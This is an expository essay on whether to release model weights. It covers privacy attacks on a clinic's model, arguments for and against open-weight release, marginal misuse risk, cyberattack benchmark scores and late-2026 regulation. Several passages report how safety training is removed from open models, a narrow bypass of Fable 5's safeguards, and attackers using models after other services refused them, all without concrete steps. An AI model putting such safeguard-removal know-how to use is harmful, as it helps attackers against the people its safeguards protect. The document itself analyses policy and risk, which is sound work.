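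Honestly trained models can still leak private data, and the size of the dataset matters a great deal. A clinic should probably not publish the weights of a model trained on a few dozen photographs. When Maciazek and Allison used DP-SGD to block their reconstructions, accuracy fell by more than 30 percentage points with ten training images and by slightly more than 10 points with 40.

With thousands of training photographs, reconstruction is much less likely and membership inference becomes the main concern. Strict differential privacy would still reduce the model's performance substantially. On the smallest X-ray collection, with 12,000 training images, a model pretrained on ImageNet reached an AUC of 88.5% without differential privacy and 59.4% with ε up to 1. The loss might be smaller for mole photographs, which look more like ImageNet pictures than X-rays do, but the clinic would have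 to measure it.

The clinic can also run LiRA on its own model before release, since it knows who was in the training set. It should look at the patients whom the attack identifies most confidently, not just at the attack's average success. A good result would show only that this attack failed, whereas differential privacy also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

Removing names from the photographs doesn't prevent membership inference, which doesn't use names. *Protecting patient privacy in clinical foundation models* (2026) argues that under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a model's provider is responsible for reducing this risk. A clinic that publishes a fine-tuned model would probably become its provider. If the clinic can't make the model both accurate and private enough, it can keep the weights and let other clinics send queries. This prevents others from reading the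 weights directly but still allows membership inference.

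## Arguments for and against releasing the weights

A clinic that keeps its fine-tuned weights private protects its patients, but other clinics then depend on it for access. Companies that train large general-purpose models face the same choice, and their decision affects far more people. Opponents of release mainly argue that attackers can use published weights to defeat systems built on the model, that a publisher can never take the weights back, and that some models can help people do serious harm.

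### Attacks on downstream systems

The argument about attackers has three premises:

1. An attacker who has a pretrained model's weights can attack the systems built on it much more effectively.
2. Attackers won't get the weights if the publisher withholds them.
3. Developers can still build good systems on a model they can't download.

The evidence that having the weights helps attackers is strong, at least for downstream models that fine-tuning has barely changed, such as the face and iris recognisers with nearly every layer frozen.

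Withholding the weights may not keep them from attackers, however. Wang and colleagues point out that an attacker can pose as a customer to get a private model. This works if the publisher sells copies of the model, since customers then receive the weights. If the publisher instead keeps the weights on its own servers and fine-tunes the model there for each customer, a false customer can only send inputs and study the outputs, which usually takes far more queries.

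Selling access makes the third premise harder to meet. Customers have to send their data to the publisher, and their systems stop working if the publisher closes the service. Withholding weights can protect downstream users from one kind of attack, but it makes them dependent on the publisher's service. It doesn't protect systems built on models that are already public.

### A release cannot be recalled

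Foundation models are large general-purpose models on which other people build. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and others, 2024) lists five properties that set open ones apart, one of which is that nobody can revoke access to them. A publisher can ask model hubs to stop distributing a file, but it can't delete the copies people already have, and those people can pass them on. If someone later finds a flaw in the model, the flaw remains in every copy that its owner doesn't replace.

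Congress had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove Chinese equipment from American phone networks. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) argues, in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, that Chinese models would be harder to remove because developers can adapt them, rename them and build them into other products without disclosing where they came from. The committees want American companies to rely less on China, but an open model from Google or Meta would be equally hard to remove.

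Supporters of release usually reply that withheld models fail in other ways, such as by becoming unavailable. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check each user's nationality in real time, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*). According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government seemed worried about a narrow method of bypassing Fable 5's safeguards, which had been used to find only a few minor software flaws that were already known. Access began to return on 1 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*). A business that had built its product on Fable 5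 lost the model for almost three weeks, while a downloaded model would have kept working.

Kapoor and colleagues note that companies regularly retire closed models, and that other researchers then can't repeat experiments that used them.

The permanence of a release is thus an advantage to users and a danger to others, and how much it matters depends on who a flaw would harm. Clinics that use a mole classifier have every reason to replace it once they learn that it contains a backdoor. But if a model turns out to be very good at breaking into computers, the people who want it for that purpose will keep their copies.

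### Misuse and marginal risk

The argument from misuse runs as follows:

1. Some models can do things that would help a criminal, such as finding security flaws and writing programs that exploit them.
2. Their developers train them to refuse harmful requests, but anyone with the weights can undo this.
3. Publishing such a model therefore gives criminals help they would not otherwise have.

Good evidence supports the first two premises. The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests how well models can carry out cyberattacks, explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that refusal training is often easy to reverse. Other protections, such as monitoring and banning users, require control over access, so a publisher loses them permanently when it releases the weights. In September 2026, Anthropic tested GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company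 Z.ai. Stokel-Walker reports that the model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and that in a separate test it complied with every harmful request once the researchers had removed its safety restrictions. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the cost of removing them at a few thousand dollars of computing.

The dispute is mostly about the third premise. Kapoor and colleagues argue that what counts is marginal risk, the risk that a release adds to what people could already do. They propose assessing it in six steps:

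1. Specify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Work out how large the risk is without open models.
3. Identify the defences that already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could deal with the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The estimated harm from releasing a model's weights depends on what the release is compared with. As an invented example, suppose 100 criminals want to carry out a certain attack. With existing tools, 60 would succeed, compared with 70 using a hosted model with imperfect safeguards and 80 using an open model. The open model adds 20 successful attacks compared with existing tools, but 10 compared with a hosted release. Hosted models belong in the comparison because their safeguards fail too. Anthropic itself suspects that no company can currently make a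 model whose safeguards can't be bypassed.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse against these steps and found six incomplete. In their own preliminary analysis, they found that open image models added considerably to the risk of fake sexual images, because people could fine-tune the models to depict a particular person and run them on a phone, and there were already victims. They found that open models added little risk from automated searches for software flaws. Attackers had long had free tools for this, defenders could use the same models, and the researchers knew of no case in which an attacker had used an open model successfully.

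That second verdict is now out of date. Z.ai published these scores for GLM-5.3 and Anthropic's Mythos 5, reported by Baptista and Chen:

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Finding and confirming security flaws (CyberGym) | 84.5% | 83.8% |
| Turning flaws into working attacks (ExploitBench) | 54.4% | 78.0% |
| Attack-development tasks completed in two hours | 105 | 181 |
| Attack-development tasks completed in six hours | 130 | 247 |

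Attackers have also started to use such models. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), an AI-written summary in an incident database, describes a hacker who used a DeepSeek model to break into systems after Western services had refused to help. The House Homeland Security Committee cites public reports that an attacker breached several large South Korean banks in autumn 2026 with a tool that ran on a DeepSeek model. Neither case shows how much the attacker could have done with older tools. DeepSeek also offers its models online, so an attacker can use one without downloading the weights.

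People who accept this evidence still disagree about how much an open model adds to the danger. Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026) notes that researchers can already find many of the same flaws without the most advanced models. Saxe's *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* implies that finding flaws is the wrong thing to measure. He argues that no single task holds up most cybercrime, but that a capable agent criminals can run privately could help them at many stages of an attack. If Saxe is right, comparing models one task at a time will underestimate the danger.

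A column in Lawfare calls the effort to withhold models "an unwinnable battle" and urges governments to prepare for a world in which anyone can run a model like Mythos 5 on a desktop computer. But even a temporary delay can be useful, because defenders with access to the closed models can find and repair flaws before everyone has the same tools. AISI found that the best open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones at cyberattacks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

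Open models were also cheaper to run. One long simulated attack cost about $85 with a closed model from Anthropic, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with a DeepSeek model that did not get as far.

Marginal risk can mislead when many companies publish one model after another. If each new model is only slightly better than the best open model before it, each release adds little risk, but ten may add a lot. Kapoor and colleagues don't present their framework as a complete guide for deciding whether to publish. It doesn't weigh risks against benefits or cover dangers that nobody has foreseen.

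### The security case for release

Supporters of open weights argue that release also makes people safer. Outsiders can test a published model without asking permission, users can run it without sending their data to anyone, and no single company or government can switch it off for everybody.

As an example of outside testing, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) downloaded GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran it on its own servers. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most openly malicious requests about hacking but never refused in ten tests that involved developing a working attack. It also answered sensitive questions about biology more often than American models did. Z.ai had published no results on its safeguards. However, none of the publicly known methods for hijacking an agent worked on GLM-5.2.

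But outsiders test closed models too. CAISI tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' interfaces, sometimes using versions with certain safeguards turned off. Anthropic says that government testers, private organisations and its own staff spent thousands of hours trying to get around Fable's safeguards before launch. Testers don't always need the weights, but without them they need the company's permission and can see only what it chooses to show them.

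Some research requires access to a model's weights. Stokel-Walker describes a 2024 study in which Andrew Arditi and colleagues found that a small part of a language model's internals could determine whether it refused a request. The finding helps researchers understand how fragile refusal training is, but other people have used it to remove that training. Arditi told Stokel-Walker that he feels "a bit torn."

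Finding flaws in released weights takes skilled people who look for them, and they are much more likely to examine a famous model than an obscure one. Most models on Hugging Face have few users, and even in the popular Caffe Model Zoo, nobody commented on the hash mismatch that Gu and colleagues found. Kapoor and colleagues point out that outsiders often need the training data, not just the weights, to find out where a bias came from or whether a test score is misleading. When someone finds a flaw in an open model, each user has to install the correction, whereas the owner of a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once.

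The case for local use is stronger. A hospital that runs a model on its own computers doesn't have to send patients' records to the model's developer. Using a hosted model can require customers to give up some privacy for safety, because monitoring that might catch criminals also records what honest customers send. Anthropic made customers of Fable 5 let it keep their data for 30 days so that it could study attempts to get around the safeguards, and admitted that this harmed its relations with them.

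However, the largest open models are too big for most users' own machines. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion weights, which take up 320 GB at one byte each. A small clinic would probably have to rent a server, so its data would go to a cloud company instead of the model's developer.

The June shutdown shows that hosted models can be a single point of failure. Open weights remove the risk that one company's decision will stop everyone's systems, but a flaw in one model could still affect them all. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that open models reduce this second risk too, because developers can customise them more, which makes the resulting systems more varied. The experiments on fine-tuned image classifiers give reason for doubt, since many attacks prepared on the public model still worked after fine-tuning.

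### Inception-v3, a face recogniser and a language model

The case for releasing Inception-v3 is easy to make. The network identifies everyday objects, has no safeguards to remove, and would give criminals almost nothing they couldn't get from many other free networks. Its release helps anyone who wants to fool a mole classifier built on it, but taking the file down now wouldn't stop them, because copies are widely available. A team worried about this can fine-tune the network heavily or train its own.

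The decision is harder for a face-recognition network such as VGG-Face. Its weights help an intruder get past a face lock, and its training pictures show real people, so leaks matter more than they would for pictures of dogs. Misuse also requires no tampering, because the network is designed to tell people apart. A stalker could use it to find someone in photographs posted online. Adapting VGG-Face to recognize new people takes only about ten pictures of each, so it is as convenient for a stalker as for a small business.

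Whether to release a face recogniser's weights depends mainly on how much better it is than the networks people can already download. VGG-Face is already public, so releasing another network of the same quality would add little risk. Releasing one that could reliably recognise people in a dark, crowded street might add much more, and its owner would have a good reason to offer it only as a service and turn some customers away. But the owner would then receive its customers' photographs, which is also a privacy risk.

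Both the benefits and the risks of releasing weights are greater for a current frontier language model. Hardly any users could train a replacement, so they need the weights to be independent of the developer. But the model may also help with cyberattacks, and no one could take it back from attackers after its release. A model that only matched GLM-5.3 at such attacks would add little risk now that GLM-5.3 is public, while one far ahead of it would deprive defenders of months to prepare. Whether it is best to release a particular model can therefore change within half a year.

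### Between open and closed

Publishers don't have to choose between a free download and complete secrecy. The table compares four middle courses.

| Course | What it protects | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Gated download: users apply for the weights | Keeps out people the publisher rejects, until a copy leaks | Honest users wait, and some are turned away |
| Fine-tuning through a service | The weights stay private, and the publisher can watch for misuse or withdraw the model | Users send their data to the publisher and have fewer ways to adapt the model |
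| Staged release: trusted partners first, everyone later | Gives defenders time to prepare | Others wait, and the final step is irreversible |
| Licence that restricts use | Gives the publisher legal rights against users who break the terms | Honest companies bear the legal burden, while criminals ignore it |

Gated downloads have a poor record for popular models. In 2023 Meta gave the weights of its language model LLaMA only to approved researchers, but copies soon spread over file-sharing networks. Kapoor and colleagues cite this as evidence that publishers can't really enforce such limits. Gating probably works better for something like a hospital's model, which has few applicants and appeals less to outsiders.

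Offering fine-tuning through a service gives developers more control than releasing the weights, though less than it appears to. Kapoor and colleagues note that customers can weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, even if they never hold the weights. Competitors can also copy some of a hosted model's abilities by training their own model on its answers. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou, 2026) describes how Anthropic responded to industrial-scale attempts to do this. The company banned tens of thousands of accounts and restricted how users could edit past conversations, accepting that some honest customers would suffer.

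Z.ai tried a staged release with GLM-5.3. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that the company delayed releasing the weights by two weeks in August 2026 because of the model's hacking ability, and gave selected security partners early access in controlled environments. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* reports that Z.ai then published the weights under the MIT licence, which allows almost any use. Two weeks may be enough to fix a few serious flaws the partners find, but many organisations take longer to install a fix. Anthropic's Mythos 5 is available only to vetted organisations, with no date for a wider release. Anthropic can keep this restriction in place because it never hands over the weights.

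### Release decisions and rules in late 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic keep the weights of their strongest models private and require organisations to register before using the models best at exploiting security flaws. Other American companies are trying to compete with China's open models. In October the startup Reflection AI released Beam, an open-weight model with 501 billion weights.

Companies' positions tend to match their commercial interests. James (2026), in *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, observes that no company on the initial list of signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had not signed. In August, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, warned about open models with advanced hacking skills, which also compete with his company's products. These interests don't make either side's arguments wrong, but they are a reason to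 prefer test results to open letters.

Hugging Face has to decide what to do with altered models after their release. Its content policy bans models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or write malicious code. It is unclear whether the ban covers models that have only had their safeguards removed. In July, Stokel-Walker counted more than 6,500 models labelled as having had their safeguards removed. Hugging Face took down the version of GLM-5.3 advertised for cyberattacks but left up another by the same person, who said it refused only 7.5% of harmful requests. Other accounts continued to advertise models for attacks, and Hugging Face did not answer questions about the difference in treatment.

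Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a program for removing safeguards, told Stokel-Walker that it only "turns a model into an answering machine". Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepted that determined criminals could remove the safeguards themselves but thought that offering the result to everyone was different. This is an argument about marginal risk, since a hub that removed the modified models would hardly affect a skilled gang but might deter people who wouldn't know how to make one.

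The US government has so far been stricter with closed models than with open ones. President Trump signed an order on AI risks in June, and officials then drew up a voluntary scheme for testing the most capable models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports that the scheme leaves out open-weight models. *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (Xinhua, 2026) adds that open-weight models might face review later if their abilities jump. The exemption made some sense while open models were well behind closed ones. But a government can order a company to switch off a hosted model, as it did in June, whereas testing an open model is most useful before release, when the publisher can still decide to withhold the weights.

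The US government has not banned Chinese open models either. Zhou describes two proposals in Congress, neither of which had become law by October. One would stop federal agencies from using Chinese models or software built on them. The other, which applies to the Department of Defense, would also cover models derived from the listed Chinese ones by fine-tuning, distillation, quantization or merging. Enforcing this would require reliable records of what each model came from, which few publishers keep. The House Homeland Security Committee also found that much of American companies' use of Chinese models was hard to track.

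The European Union's AI Act exempts publishers of open general-purpose models from preparing technical documentation for regulators and for developers who build on the models, but they still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. The exemption doesn't apply to models that pose a "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Under the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a licence doesn't count as open if it allows only research or makes large companies negotiate separate terms. Publishers who use a licence to prevent misuse may therefore lose the exemption.

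The guidelines also cover people who modify a general-purpose model. As a rule, they take on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original, and then only for their own changes. If the original took 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold is 10²⁴. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, so most developers who adapt an open model have no duties under this part of the Act. Someone who spends a few thousand dollars removing a model's safeguards also has none, because the threshold depends on how much computing a change took, not on how dangerous it made the model.
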